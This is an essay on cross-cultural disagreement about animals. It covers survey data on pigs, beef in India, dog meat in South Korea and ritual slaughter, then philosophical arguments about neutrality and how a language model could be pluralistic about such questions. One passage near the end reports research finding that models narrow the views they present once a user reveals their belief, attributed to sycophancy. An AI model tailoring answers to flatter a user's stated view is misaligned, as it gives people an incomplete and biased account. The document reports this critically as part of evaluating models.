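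Countries differ much more about pigs than about farmed animals in general. National averages for farmed animals range from 5.61 in Bangladesh to 6.61 in Chile, a span of one point, while the averages for pigs span more than four. Pakistan's average of 2.33 means that no more than a third of respondents there could have rated pig welfare as important at all, whereas in Chile at least 82% must have done so. The two countries disagree about pigs, and knowing which one a person comes from helps predict their view.

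Faunalytics' *Views On Animals Shaped By Cultural And Personal Factors* covers a 2025 paper based on a survey of 20,996 people in 23 countries. The survey was about speciesism, which means giving a being less moral weight because of its species. Critics object that the word makes an ordinary moral view sound like a prejudice, but researchers use it to name an attitude they can measure. Respondents in the countries classed as Eastern agreed more strongly that humans may use animals as resources, while those in Western countries were more likely to believe that animals feel pain and emotions.

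People's reasons for eating meat differed less clearly between East and West, and respondents within each group of countries varied widely in how natural, normal, necessary or nice they thought it was. Liberals were less speciesist than conservatives, and this link was as strong in the East as in the West. Women were also less speciesist than men, while age made no meaningful difference. The survey did not cover Africa or the Middle East, and its samples were not fully representative, so "East" and "West" are rough labels.

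### Beef in India and dog in South Korea

Indians' diets differ by religion far more than the answers about farmed animals differ by country. *Eight-in-ten Indians limit meat in their diets*, a report by the American polling organization Pew Research Center, found that 39% of Indian adults called themselves vegetarian, including 92% of Jains, 44% of Hindus, 10% of Christians and 8% of Muslims. Pew interviewed a nationally representative sample of 29,999 adults face to face in 17 languages between November 2019 and March 2020. Only 109 of them were Jains, so the Jain figure is less precise, but the gap between Jains and Muslims is far too large to be due to sampling error.

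Pew also asked what disqualifies someone from belonging to a religion. Among Hindus, 72% said that a person who eats beef cannot be Hindu, but only 49% said this of a person who does not believe in God. Among Muslims, 77% ruled out anyone who eats pork and 60% anyone who does not believe in God. Even larger shares of Sikhs (82%) and Jains (85%) than of Hindus ruled out anyone who eats beef, while Buddhists were evenly split. Most Hindus in India therefore treat avoiding beef as a condition of being Hindu, though scholars may dispute whether protecting cows is fundamental to Hinduism.

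These answers concern who counts as a Hindu and do not establish that a Hindu would object to a Christian neighbour's beef curry. Pew came closer to that question by asking whether people would eat in the home of someone whose religion has different rules about food. At least six in ten Muslims, Christians and Buddhists said they would, as did slightly fewer than half of Hindus and Sikhs and only 24% of Jains. The user in Case A wants a beef curry recipe in Gujarat. Guessing what that user eats from the national religion would often give the wrong answer, and the national religion is an even weaker guide to what the user thinks is acceptable for others to eat.

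South Korea shows how fast a norm can change. *Korean′s Recognition on Edibility of Dog Meat* (2000) surveyed 1,502 adults and found that 83% had eaten dog. Nearly two thirds of the sample were men, who were more likely than women to have eaten it, so a balanced sample would have given about 80%. Gallup Korea's polls, reported in Blue Roof Politics' *Dog Meat Falls Out of Favor* (2022), are better for measuring change because they repeat the same questions. Between 2015 and 2022, approval of eating dogs fell from 37% to 17%, and the share who had eaten dog in the past year fell from 27% to 8%.

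Polls on whether to end the trade are much less consistent. Nation Thailand's *‘Over 500,000 dogs are raised for meat in Korea’* (2022) reports one run by a joint panel of government and civilian members. Choi, Joo and Chun (2024), in *A Legal Ban on Dog Meat Production*, surveyed members of an online panel. The other two polls come from campaign groups. Humane Society International's *86% of South Koreans have no plans to eat dog meat* reports its own poll, and The Korea Herald's *9 out 10 S. Koreans say they won't eat dog meat* (2024) reports one by the Korean group Aware.

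| Poll | Date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | April 2022 | 1,000 adults, online | 64% supported a legal ban |
| Government-civilian panel | May 2022 | 1,514 adults | 56% said Korea should stop eating dog meat |
| HSI | August 2023 | 1,500 people aged 18 to 59, online | 57% supported a ban on the industry |
| Aware | December 2023 | 2,000 adults | More than 80% supported a ban |

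The last two polls were taken only four months apart. Opinion may have moved as parliament took up the ban, but a jump of more than 20 points is more likely to reflect differences in wording and sampling. Both sponsors wanted a ban, so their sympathies don't explain the jump. All four polls found a majority against the trade, but the size of that majority is uncertain.

Choi and colleagues also asked for reasons. Of the 36% who did not support a ban, 81% said that people have the right to eat whatever they want. Only 19% of all respondents regarded dog meat as a traditional cultural practice, while 67% thought that producing it involves abusing animals. Koreans who did not support a ban therefore mostly appealed to personal freedom, an argument that meat eaters in other countries could also make, whereas people abroad who defend dog meat usually appeal to Korean culture.

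Age may predict who eats dog meat better than it predicts who supports a ban, so this may not simply be a dispute between generations. In the survey, sex, age, education, income, politics and religion together explained only about 7% of the variation in support for a ban. Adding pet ownership and general attitudes to animals raised this to 34%, and with those taken into account, older people were slightly more in favour of the ban than younger ones. In HSI's poll, too, people in their fifties were somewhat more likely than average to think that all dogs deserve equal care. But the customers still ordering dog stew at Moran Market, near Seoul, are mostly elderly, and AsiaOne quotes a restaurant owner whose regulars are in their seventies, eighties and nineties. HSI's poll included nobody over 59, and online panels probably reach few people in their eighties.

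Younger Koreans also disagree among themselves about dog meat. In *Resolving South Korea's Dog Meat Conflict*, Eun and Lee (2026) studied university students using Q methodology, in which participants rank a set of statements and researchers look for shared patterns in the rankings. The method can identify different points of view but does not measure how common each one is. Eun and Lee describe the conflict as being between deeply held opposing views.

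### Facts, circumstances and values

Two people may disagree about how to treat an animal because they disagree about the facts, live in different circumstances, or hold different values. One way to tell these apart is to ask what would end the disagreement. Better evidence should settle a dispute about facts, and people whose circumstances differ should agree once they have the same options. If they still disagree when they have the same evidence and options, their values differ.

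Doubts about whether fish feel pain can explain only a small part of how people treat them, though people often assume that those who treat fish badly have such doubts. In all fourteen countries that Sinclair and colleagues surveyed, most respondents agreed that fish can feel pain, from 69% in Sudan to 95% in Bangladesh. (The paper's text gives 78% as the overall figure, but that is the American result, and the simple average of the fourteen countries is 83%.) People were less sure that fish have emotions; 86% thought so in Thailand and 60% in Nigeria.

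In *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind*, Neldner, Maurits and colleagues (2026) asked about animal minds more openly. They interviewed 1,025 children and adolescents and 190 adults in 33 urban and rural communities, asking whether animals have thoughts and feelings and, if so, whether these are like those of humans. In every society, people generally said that animals have both but don't think as humans do. Their answers varied more on whether animals feel as humans do, which is more likely to matter to someone deciding whether to boil a crab alive.

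Translation is especially difficult in this kind of study. Neldner and colleagues had local collaborators choose the closest words for "thoughts" and "feelings" in each language. Interviews from the Republic of the Congo were then translated twice, first into French and then into English or German. Some of the variation in answers about feelings could come from differences in word meaning, since "feelings" can refer to anything from an itch to grief and other languages may divide that range differently.

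The dispute over slaughter without stunning is partly about whether stunning reduces pain. *Consumers' Attitudes towards Animal Suffering*, a review of earlier research, cites a study of British halal consumers in which 69% denied that it does. In another British study, of halal scholars and consumers, 78% believed that an animal slaughtered without stunning feels less pain because the knife itself acts as a stun. The EU's Court of Justice relied on a scientific consensus that stunning does reduce pain. Evidence might change some of these people's minds about pain, but it would not resolve the objection of the Jewish applicants in the Belgian case, who held that any stunning makes meat non-kosher.

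Many people are also mistaken about farming in their own country. In the 23-country study of personal connection to animals, respondents guessed on average that 50 to 70% of their country's meat came from factory farms. This was too low in 86% of the countries, where the true figure was at least 75%. Someone who defends eating meat while picturing cows in a field may not be defending the farms their meat came from. Their disagreement with a vegetarian could shrink if both had the same information, though it might not disappear.

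The effect of people's circumstances is harder to separate out. In Bangladesh, 83% of respondents called the welfare of farmed animals important, but only 53% said they would pay more for products kinder to animals. The researchers had tried to remove the effect of income by starting the statement about paying more with "If I could afford it", but they suggest that people with little money may find it hard to imagine having enough to spare. They also suggest that villagers who live off their livestock may call its welfare important because healthy animals produce more. If so, a Bangladeshi farmer and a Chilean office worker can give the same answer for different reasons, and they might disagree when cruelty is profitable.

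Some differences remain when people share the same beliefs about animals' minds. *The moral standing of animals* (2019) reports that people value individuals of some species less than others even after researchers account for beliefs about intelligence and sentience, the capacity to feel. In Choi and colleagues' survey of South Koreans, 59% said that pets should not be used for food, while 24% saw no difference between pets and other livestock. People can hold the majority view without believing that a dog feels more than a pig, if they think that living with dogs creates obligations to them.

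The three kinds of disagreement also influence each other. Neldner and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who eat meat were more likely to deny that cows, pigs and chickens have complex emotions and thoughts. If some people doubt animals' mental capacities because they want to keep eating meat, better evidence will persuade them less than it should. In the 2025 study of speciesism, people who believed more strongly that animals feel pain and emotions tended to be less speciesist, but also more convinced that eating animals is normal, natural and nice. According to the study's summary, people who recognize animals' suffering may feel more need to justify their meals.

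### What people say and what they eat

Some of the concern for animals in these surveys reflects who answered. Sinclair and colleagues recruited most of their respondents in public places, partly to avoid attracting only animal lovers. But during the pandemic they recruited their Brazilian sample through an Instagram advertisement for research on "the relationship between people and animals", and Brazil had one of the highest scores. Chile and Australia scored as high with mostly face-to-face interviews, so the advertisement probably doesn't fully explain Brazil's score. In China, 85% of respondents had been to university, and 82% called the welfare of farmed animals important, compared with 46% in a 2018 study who said it was important for farmed animals to be well cared for. Chinese opinion may have changed, but the students and graduates in the later sample probably account for some of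 the difference.

People also adjust their answers to what they think others want to hear, especially when an interviewer questions them in person. In Choi and colleagues' survey, 79% of respondents had a negative view of eating dog, but 93% thought that society did. People who believe that nearly everyone disapproves have a reason not to admit that they have eaten it, although an online questionnaire gives them more privacy than an interview. Sales figures would be a useful check, but The Straits Times reports that there are no statistics on trends in dog meat consumption.

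Even sincere survey answers may not match what people do. Pew let Indians decide for themselves what "vegetarian" means, so the 39% who said they were vegetarian were describing how they see themselves as much as what they eat. In Sinclair and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents said they would pay more for products kinder to animals if they could afford to. Shoppers often don't do what they tell researchers they will, but many of these respondents have had little chance to try, because such products, apart from eggs, are still scarce in Brazil and can cost two and a half times as much as ordinary ones.

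## Does moral disagreement about animals give a reason for neutrality?

Better information and equal incomes would probably shrink the disagreement about animals without ending it. Many people conclude that a powerful institution should therefore keep its own opinion on the subject to itself. Their argument has two premises:

1. Informed, reasonable people persistently disagree about how humans may treat animals.
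2. A powerful institution that everyone shares should not impose one side of such a disagreement.

If both are true, the institution should stay neutral about animals or defer to each person's own view. This argument is modeled on religious toleration. European governments slowly stopped telling their subjects how to worship, partly because no church could convince the others and attempts to settle the matter by force went badly.

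The argument also assumes that a neutral option exists. A government can be neutral in its reasons without being neutral in its effects. If it lets each butcher decide whether to stun a lamb, it may hold no view about Islam or about lambs, but more lambs will be conscious when their throats are cut than if it required stunning.

### How reasonable is the disagreement?

Some of the disagreement in the surveys comes from mistakes about farming or wishful thinking about animals' minds. But people who have thought hard about the question disagree too. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, about half thought it was permissible to eat meat and other animal products in ordinary circumstances, and somewhat fewer thought eating meat was wrong.

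In *Afterword* (2017), an essay on multiculturalism and animal rights, the political philosopher Will Kymlicka writes that virtually all philosophers who have evaluated practices such as eating meat and visiting zoos have found them unacceptable. He may be roughly right about specialists, though Peter Carruthers and R. G. Frey are well-known exceptions. But people who already think animals matter are more likely to specialize in animal ethics, so agreement among specialists is weaker evidence than it looks.

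In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls explained why people who reason well can still disagree. He listed several causes, which he called the burdens of judgment: the evidence may be complicated, people may weigh the same considerations differently, moral concepts have vague edges, and people's life experience affects how they see a case. All of these apply to animals. Scientists still argue about what a crab feels, and someone who grew up killing chickens on a farm will probably understand the word "cruelty" differently from someone who grew up with a parrot. By this standard, people can reasonably disagree about killing a well-kept sheep for food, but not about setting fire to a cat for fun.

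Rawls defended a narrower principle than the argument for neutrality requires. He held that citizens should rely on reasons others could reasonably accept when they decide constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice. He did not count our relation to animals and the rest of nature among these questions, so he let citizens vote on it according to their wider moral or religious convictions. On his view, a majority could ban battery cages for reasons that a minority rejects. Ritual slaughter is a harder case because Rawls counts freedom of religion as a basic liberty.

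### Pluralism, relativism and uncertainty

People who favour neutrality often say there is "no right answer" about animals. They may mean that the answer varies with culture, that several answers are defensible, or that nobody knows which answer is right.

Moral relativists think that moral judgments are true only relative to the standards of a culture or a person. On this view, "eating dog is wrong" could be true in Seoul and false in Hanoi without people in either city being mistaken. Relativism supports tolerance less well than people expect, because a relativist has no independent standard by which to object if a culture's standards include forcing its rules on others. The premise that institutions should not impose their views is also a moral judgment, so for a relativist it would hold only where people already accept it.

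Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas most associated with value pluralism, insisted he was not a relativist. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), he compared relativism to one person preferring coffee and another champagne, which leaves them nothing more to discuss. Berlin thought people pursue many genuine ends, and that we can understand why someone in a distant culture would live by ends we do not share. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he argued that such ends can conflict, so we sometimes have to choose between them and lose something valuable either way.

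Berlin was writing about human ends, but a pluralist can extend the idea to animals and count a lamb's freedom from pain among the genuine goods. She can also condemn the man who burns the cat, because his amusement is not a good of comparable importance.

Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, apply pluralism to language models. They distinguish pluralism from relativism and from monism, the belief in one ultimate moral truth. They say conflicting values need not be equal, because some may be more coherent, more inclusive or better suited to the circumstances. They use pluralism to describe whose values a model's text favours, and are careful not to infer from this which values it ought to favour. Many arguments from disagreement to neutrality depend on that inference but include no defence of it.

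Some pluralists also think that values can be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. Philosophers such as Joseph Raz test for this with small improvements. Suppose legislators cannot say whether it is better to permit a rite or to require stunning. If the two options were exactly equal, making stunning slightly cheaper should make requiring it the better option. If the legislators still cannot say which is better, the options were probably not equal, and the values behind them may not fit on one scale. The legislators must still choose, and leaving the rite alone is one of the options they could not rank, so incommensurability supports neutrality no more than it supports a ban.

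Someone who is morally uncertain may believe that there is a single right answer but not know what it is. One common method treats this like uncertainty about facts, multiplying how bad an act would be if a moral view were true by the probability that the view is true. Suppose a cook thinks there is a 20% chance that a crab's pain matters morally, and that boiling the crab alive would do 50 units of harm if so. The expected harm is 10 units, so killing the crab quickly first would be worth 1 unit of trouble to the cook. These numbers are invented, but when caution takes so little trouble compared with the expected harm, doubt is a reason to be careful.

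Ritual slaughter is a harder case because either banning or allowing it could be a serious mistake. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a ban would prevent 40 units of morally important harm to animals, and a 60% chance that it would do 30 units of such harm to believers. The ban then prevents 20 expected units of harm and causes 18. If the first probability is 40% instead, the ban prevents only 16 and does more harm than good. Few people could say with confidence whether 50% or 40% is right, and anyone who thinks the values are incommensurable will deny that the two harms can be measured in the same unit.

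### Animals and the social contract

Rawls argued that fair principles are those people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or place in society. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he limited justice to moral persons, roughly those who can form a plan of life and have a sense of justice. He thought cruelty to animals was wrong but not unjust. Garner's *Much Ado About Nothing?* (2012) examines several attempts to include animals in this kind of social contract.

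David Richards proposed in 1971 that the people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance would know that humans generally sympathize with animals, and would protect them for that reason. Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, doubted this, pointing out that such sympathy is far from universal and mostly goes to pets, not to animals on farms or in laboratories. Other philosophers would also keep the people choosing the rules from knowing their own species, so that any of them might turn out to be a pig. Barry thought this could work. Rawls's contract already represented newborn babies, and Barry saw no reason why it could not also represent a dog.

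But Barry's own theory leaves animals worse off. He replaced the veil with a negotiation, adapted from T. M. Scanlon, in which people who know who they are look for principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Garner points out that the negotiators all know they are human, so an animal's interests count only if some human cares about them. A rule against pointless cruelty might survive, but a meat company could veto most limits on factory farming because they would cost it money. Garner also considers appointing trustees to represent animals, which he thinks could work in practice. But under the contract theories he discusses, animals would get a trustee only if enough humans insisted.

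Kymlicka would start from politics instead. He told Marshall, in *Multiculturalism, Animal Rights and Inclusive Citizenship*, that human exceptionalism rests mainly on political rather than moral status. In *Zoopolis* (2011), he and the writer Sue Donaldson argued that domesticated animals should be citizens, with humans who know them well helping to interpret what they want. Few people accept this, but it addresses the gap in the contract theories. An agreement can be fair to every human who accepts it and still be unfair to sheep, because nobody represented them in the negotiations.

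Bertram (2003), in *Cruelty to animals*, approved when a court in Bristol fined a stable owner for maiming and neglecting her horses and banned her from keeping any for life. But he thought that both liberals and libertarians would struggle to justify laws against cruelty, even though these laws are uncontroversial. Some liberals answer that the law should respect citizens who are deeply committed to animals' welfare. They can then defend religious exemptions in the same way, since religious convictions are just as deep. The weakness of this answer is that it makes the horses' pain matter to the law only because it matters to other people.

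### Who bears the cost of tolerance?

The main objection to neutrality is that we owe people tolerance only in how they run their own lives. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. Fasting or refusing pork mostly affects the person who does it, but cutting the throat of a conscious sheep harms the sheep.

Peter Singer gives a reason to count the sheep among the "others". In *Animal Liberation* (1975), he argued that any being that can feel pain has an interest in avoiding it, and that similar interests deserve similar weight whatever the species. A person's life can still be worth more than a sheep's, because a person has interests that a sheep lacks, such as plans for next year. Singer applied this view in 2012, when he defended a proposed Dutch ban on ritual slaughter without stunning. He argued that requiring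 stunning does not stop Jews or Muslims from practising their religion, since neither religion requires them to eat meat.

In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Animals?* (2003), the philosopher Paula Casal argues against exempting cultural and religious practices from animal cruelty laws. Her premise is one that most Western governments and citizens already accept, that people should not kill an animal painfully when they could use a gentler method. The argument does not require that animals have rights or that their suffering matters as much as ours. If these laws exist to spare animals pain, a practice's religious or cultural importance is not a reason to exempt it, because the animal feels no less pain.

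Bertram (2004) discussed Casal's article with readers of the blog Crooked Timber in *Multiculturalism and animal cruelty*. He asked them to imagine a religion that allows vegetarianism but requires an unusually cruel method of slaughter for any meat its members eat. A ban on this method would make life harder for these believers, but Bertram did not think it would violate their religious freedom, because they have no duty to eat meat.

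The economist John Quiggin replied in the comments that the same reasoning would let a government hold elections on a minority's holy day, since voting is often voluntary too. He was right that burdening an optional activity can be unfair. But nobody suffers when an election moves to another day, and Quiggin did not claim that religious objections should always outweigh animal welfare. The premise that believers have no duty to kill animals is also not quite true of Islam. Muslims sacrifice animals at the festival of Eid al-Adha, and Hanafi jurists consider this obligatory for those who can afford it.

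Barry also opposed exemptions for ritual slaughter, but in *Culture and Equality* (2001) he objected to making a general law and then excusing a group from it. In his view, either the law's purpose is important enough to bind everyone, or the law should not exist. He accepted that some believers would have to give up meat, but he did not consider this unjust, since the law would offer them the same options as everyone else and their own beliefs would rule some out. *Liberalism and Membership*, a review of the book, notes that Barry was especially critical of exemptions that judges create for religious practitioners. In a 2018 paper on religious slaughter in Britain and Germany, Raza traces such objections to the premise that religion is neither special nor distinct.

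Barry's choice between a law for everyone and no law at all is too simple as a general rule. A country can excuse pacifists from conscription and still defend itself, because it does not need every recruit. His argument works better for slaughter, because an exemption fully affects each animal it covers. But his theory of justice does not easily support his conclusion that hunting and ritual slaughter are indefensible. As Garner shows, the negotiators in Barry's theory would protect animals only as far as other humans wanted them to.

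A defender of neutrality can reply that people disagree about whether animals are among the "others" whom Mill wanted to protect. This is a fair answer to Singer, whose principle of equal consideration is itself disputed. It works less well against Casal, because hardly anyone in the debate thinks that an animal's pain counts for nothing. If the question is how much it counts, leaving the answer to each individual lets the person who causes the pain decide.

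### Religious and cultural defences

Most religious defenders of slaughter without stunning oppose cruelty to animals, rather than asking others to tolerate it for the sake of faith. Jewish law forbids causing animals needless suffering, and a trained slaughterer must check the knife for nicks before making the cut. In a well-known saying of Muhammad, God requires excellence in everything, so a person who slaughters must sharpen the blade and spare the animal distress. Muslims also name God over the animal because they believe its life belongs to God and humans may take it only with God's permission. To believers who see slaughter this way, killing thousands of animals an hour in a factory without naming God over them may seem the more callous method.

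In *The Prohibition of Ritual Slaughtering (Kosher Shechita and Halal)* (2006), Pablo Lerner and Alfredo Rabello argued that freedom of religion requires states to respect minorities who practise ritual slaughter, even if those states recognize the importance of sparing animals unnecessary suffering. They also argued that a ban discriminates needlessly. Other defenders of ritual slaughter reply to Barry and Singer that an exemption can be the only way to respect believers as people with their own moral commitments. Under a ban, a Jewish family that gives up meat may lose dishes it has eaten on the Sabbath for generations. It also learns that the state considers its method of slaughter too cruel to permit, although its tradition presents that method as merciful.

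Several of Bertram's readers argued that much of the suffering in religious slaughter comes from how slaughterhouses restrain the animal, and that better equipment, such as the designs of the American animal scientist Temple Grandin, can reduce it. Singer described a similar problem in *Animal Liberation*. American hygiene rules prohibited letting slaughtered cattle fall in the blood of other animals, while religious rules required cattle to be conscious when killed, so slaughterhouses hoisted conscious animals by one leg. Neither rule was meant to cause that suffering, and better restraints could reduce it without changing the rite.

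Better stunning equipment cannot resolve a disagreement when the ritual requires the animal to cry out. In 2007 the family of Tony Yengeni, a South African politician who had just left prison, slaughtered a bull in a cleansing ritual. In Xhosa tradition, the bull's bellow is a sign that the ancestors have accepted the offering, and a stunned bull cannot bellow. Behrens (2008), in *Tony Yengeni's Ritual Slaughter*, weighs the family's cultural claim against the obligation not to cause animals unnecessary pain. The answer depends largely on whether the pain was unnecessary. The family had a reason for it, but a critic who does not believe that ancestors listen will not accept it as a reason.

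Religious claims can also conflict with one another. The Sikh code of conduct forbids eating meat from animals slaughtered according to Muslim ritual. *The problem of ritual slaughter* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025) argues that British shops sell meat from ritually slaughtered but stunned animals as ordinary meat, so millions of buyers unknowingly take part in rites alien to them. The article calls for a ban on slaughter without stunning, but clear labels would help a Sikh shopper more, since they may object to the ritual whether or not the animal was conscious.

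### The charge of selective enforcement

Kymlicka agrees with Casal that tradition cannot excuse cruelty, and notes that slavery and forced marriage were traditions too. He asks why the public demands a justification from minorities in particular. If everyone must justify how they treat animals, that includes people who eat meat because they like the taste as much as it includes halal butchers, and the meat eaters are far more numerous. Kymlicka observes that people in Western countries eat millions of factory-farmed pigs without comment, while an immigrant eating a dog becomes national news.

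Kymlicka traces this double standard partly to colonialism. European colonizers treated kindness to animals as a test of civilization, even though they hunted foxes for sport. They assumed that other peoples were uncivilized and concluded that those peoples must mistreat animals. Kymlicka adds that some far-right parties in Europe have little interest in animal welfare but now campaign against ritual slaughter to tell Muslims that they do not belong.

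Kymlicka and Donaldson developed the political side of this argument in *Animal Rights, Multiculturalism and the Left* (2014). They write that many people see animal advocacy as "performing whiteness", and that progressive groups avoid it for fear of damaging fragile alliances with racial minorities. Hsiung, an animal rights activist, quotes this passage in *Why Race Matters (especially for Animal Rights Activists)* (2014) and asks whether the movement should stop targeting distant cultures and push harder to change its members' own communities.

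Evidence from British slaughterhouses partly supports the charge. Britain has allowed exemptions for religious slaughter since 1928, starting in Scotland, and they have been controversial ever since, according to LSE's *The ethical quandary of non-stun animal slaughter*. But ordinary slaughter also relies on imperfect methods, such as bolt guns and electrified water baths, because a lethal injection would make the meat inedible. The public may also overestimate how much halal meat comes from unstunned animals. In a one-week survey in September 2013, Britain's Food Standards Agency found that 84% of animals killed by halal methods had been stunned. Live Science's *We Don't Care About How Farm Animals Live*, an opinion piece, criticizes people who worry about an animal's last moments in a small religious slaughterhouse but are indifferent to industrial slaughterhouses.

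An American case shows how a court can deal with selective enforcement without approving of the practice itself. In 1987 the city of Hialeah, Florida, passed rules against animal sacrifice after a church of the Afro-Cuban religion Santería announced plans to open there. The rules still allowed hunting, fishing, pest control and kosher slaughter. The US Supreme Court unanimously struck them down in 1993 because they singled out the killing of animals by one religion. The city could still have passed a general law on how people may kill animals.

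However, a country could treat ritual slaughter and factory farming consistently by permitting both or by restricting both, and restricting both would be much better for the animals. Kymlicka accepts that reformers cannot tackle everything at once and may have good reasons to begin with a small problem, but he objects when they choose it out of prejudice. He therefore recommends campaigns against the majority's farms, zoos and laboratories.

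Some antiracists resist even that, because racists have long compared the people they despise to animals, and a sharp line between humans and animals can seem like a protection worth keeping. Kymlicka responds by citing psychological experiments in which people who read that humans are unique and superior then showed more prejudice against human outsiders than people who read that humans are similar to other animals. The experiments measured attitudes just after the reading, so the effect may not last, but the results are evidence against the idea that respecting animals must harm vulnerable people.

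### What an adviser may say

An adviser cannot ban anything, so the case against using state power applies only weakly to advice. But an adviser whom millions of people consult can still shift opinion, and may make a contested view look like common sense, for example when people ask whether it is wrong to slaughter a lamb without stunning it.

| Position | What the adviser may say | What the adviser should avoid |
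|---|---|---|
| Relativism | What follows from the standards of a particular community | Calling one community's standards better than another's |
| Berlin's pluralism | Which goods conflict, what each choice gives up, and that some acts are plainly wrong | Presenting one ranking of the goods as the only rational one |
| Moral uncertainty | A tentative view, how confident it is, and which precautions are cheap | Treating doubt as a reason to ignore the risk |
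| Rawls's political liberalism | Its own view, since advice is not law | Asking the state to restrict a basic liberty for reasons others could not accept |
| Singer and Casal's objection | That the lamb's pain counts and that less painful methods exist | Treating the matter as the butcher's private business |
| Barry's view of exemptions | That the same standard applies to everyone | Giving believers a more lenient standard |
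| Kymlicka and Donaldson's view | That ritual slaughter needs a justification, and so does ordinary slaughter | Criticizing only the minority |
| The religious defence | What the rite requires and why believers consider it humane | Assuming that believers are indifferent to suffering |

The argument from disagreement gives the adviser a reason to be modest. The adviser should not present a contested ranking of values as settled, and it should be able to explain the butcher's reasons in words he would recognize. It has no comparable reason to withhold facts or pretend the lamb's pain is a matter of taste.

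Every position in the table lets the adviser tell the halal butcher in Case C what Flemish law requires and which Muslim authorities accept reversible stunning. The positions differ more over whether it should mention the lamb's pain when he has asked only for help with planning. Singer's principle gives it a reason to do so, but the same principle applies to a customer who wants a recipe for factory-farmed bacon. An adviser that lectures the butcher but helps with the bacon without comment applies a double standard that Singer, Barry and Kymlicka would all reject.

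## What would it mean for a model to be pluralistic about animals?

A company that wants its model to be modest about contested questions might decide to make it "pluralistic" about animals, but that could mean several things. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralism: Overton, steerable and distributional. Each leads to a different answer to the question "Is it acceptable to eat beef?"

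### Three answers about beef

Overton pluralism means giving the range of views that people hold on a question in one answer, without choosing among them. It is named after the "Overton window", the political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Asked whether it is wrong to eat beef, an Overton-pluralistic model would reply that many people see nothing wrong with it, that many Hindus object because they revere the cow, and that some people object to killing any animal that can suffer. It might add that others accept beef only if the animal lived well or was killed according to religious rules.

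Sorensen and colleagues want models to cover the reasonable answers to a question, not two sides of everything. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. They call an answer correct if it can be conclusively verified, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it, so a model need not offer a defence of setting fire to a cat.

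Popularity is a doubtful test of what is reasonable, though. In much of the eighteenth-century world, it would have counted the defence of slavery as reasonable. It could also exclude the views of Jains, who have argued about harm to animals for over two thousand years but make up less than one percent of Indians. Sorensen and colleagues allow developers to set further limits on what counts as reasonable, such as for safety, but developers who do this are making some of the moral judgements themselves.

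Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a particular perspective when asked to. If a user wants to know what the Jain sutras imply about beef, the model should say that eating it is wrong because killing the cow harms a living being. If the user asks for a Muslim jurist's view, the model should say that beef is permitted when the animal has been properly slaughtered. "Answer as a Hindu" is harder because Hindus disagree, so the model has to pick one view or describe several. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering by such broad labels can reduce people to stereotypes.

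Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer as often as a specified population does. If 60% of that population considers eating beef acceptable, a model asked about it in 100 separate conversations should say yes about 60 times and no about 40 times. This is useful for simulating a population or testing a survey before paying to run it. It is an odd way to give advice, because two neighbours could ask the same question and get opposite answers by chance.

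Standard training may also work against distributional pluralism. Companies commonly train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Sorensen and colleagues object that this fits the model to an average preference and treats variation between people as noise. Their early experiments suggested that such training makes a model's answers match the spread of human answers less closely.

A model that is good at one kind of pluralism can be bad at another. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* that models cover fewer views once the user's belief is revealed, which they attribute to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. A Hindu user who mentions her views on cows before asking about beef may therefore get fewer of the other arguments, even though she never asked for an answer from a Hindu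 perspective.

### Whose disagreement?

"The range of views that people hold" depends on which people. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, surveyed research available up to 14 October 2026 and argue that a claim about pluralism must also state whose judgments define success. Those people are the reference population. For the question about beef, the choice makes a large difference:

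| Reference population | Whose views about beef the model would have to reflect | What the average can hide |
|---|---|---|
| The world | Everyone's, including those of people who have never met an objection to beef | That objections are concentrated in some places and religions |
| India | Hindus, Muslims, Christians and others, in proportion to their numbers | How far the religions differ |
| Hindus in India | Hindus who would never eat beef and Hindus who do | Differences between regions and castes |
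| One state, such as Gujarat or Kerala | People of several religions who live under the same cattle law | How far the religions within the state differ |

The user in Case A, who wants a beef curry recipe in Gujarat, may belong to all four of these populations, and pluralism alone doesn't determine which one the model should use.

A narrower population is not always better. Wu and Bodhwani point out that each further division leaves fewer respondents per group, which makes the estimates less certain. For example, dividing the 109 Jains in Pew's survey of India by state and age would leave groups of only a handful of people.

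Often nobody has collected the necessary data. Pew did not ask Indians whether eating beef is acceptable, so a company that wanted its model to match Indian opinion on that question would have to commission a poll.

### How a perfect average can be wrong about everyone

Wu and Bodhwani write the condition for distributional pluralism roughly as follows, where M is the model's distribution of answers and H is the human one:

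M(y | x, g) ≈ H(y | x, g)

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer and g is the reference population. Under this condition, the model gives each answer with a probability close to the share of that population who would give it.

A common measure of how close they are is the total variation distance. For each possible answer, take the difference between the model's share and the population's share, ignoring whether it is positive or negative. Then add up the differences and halve the total:

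TV(M, H) = ½ Σ |M(y) − H(y)|

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. A distance of 0.2 means that 20 of every 100 answers would have to change for the two to match.

This hypothetical example adapts one of Wu and Bodhwani's. Half the people in a country follow religion A and half follow religion B. A pollster asks everyone whether it is acceptable to eat beef, and researchers ask a model to answer as members of each religion would.

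| | Religion A, saying yes | Religion B, saying yes | Whole country, saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 80% | 45% |
| Model | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Total variation distance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

For religion A, the distance is ½ × (|0.80 − 0.10| + |0.20 − 0.90|) = 0.7. The model swaps the two religions' answers but still matches the national average perfectly, so a company that tested it only against the national figures would report no error.

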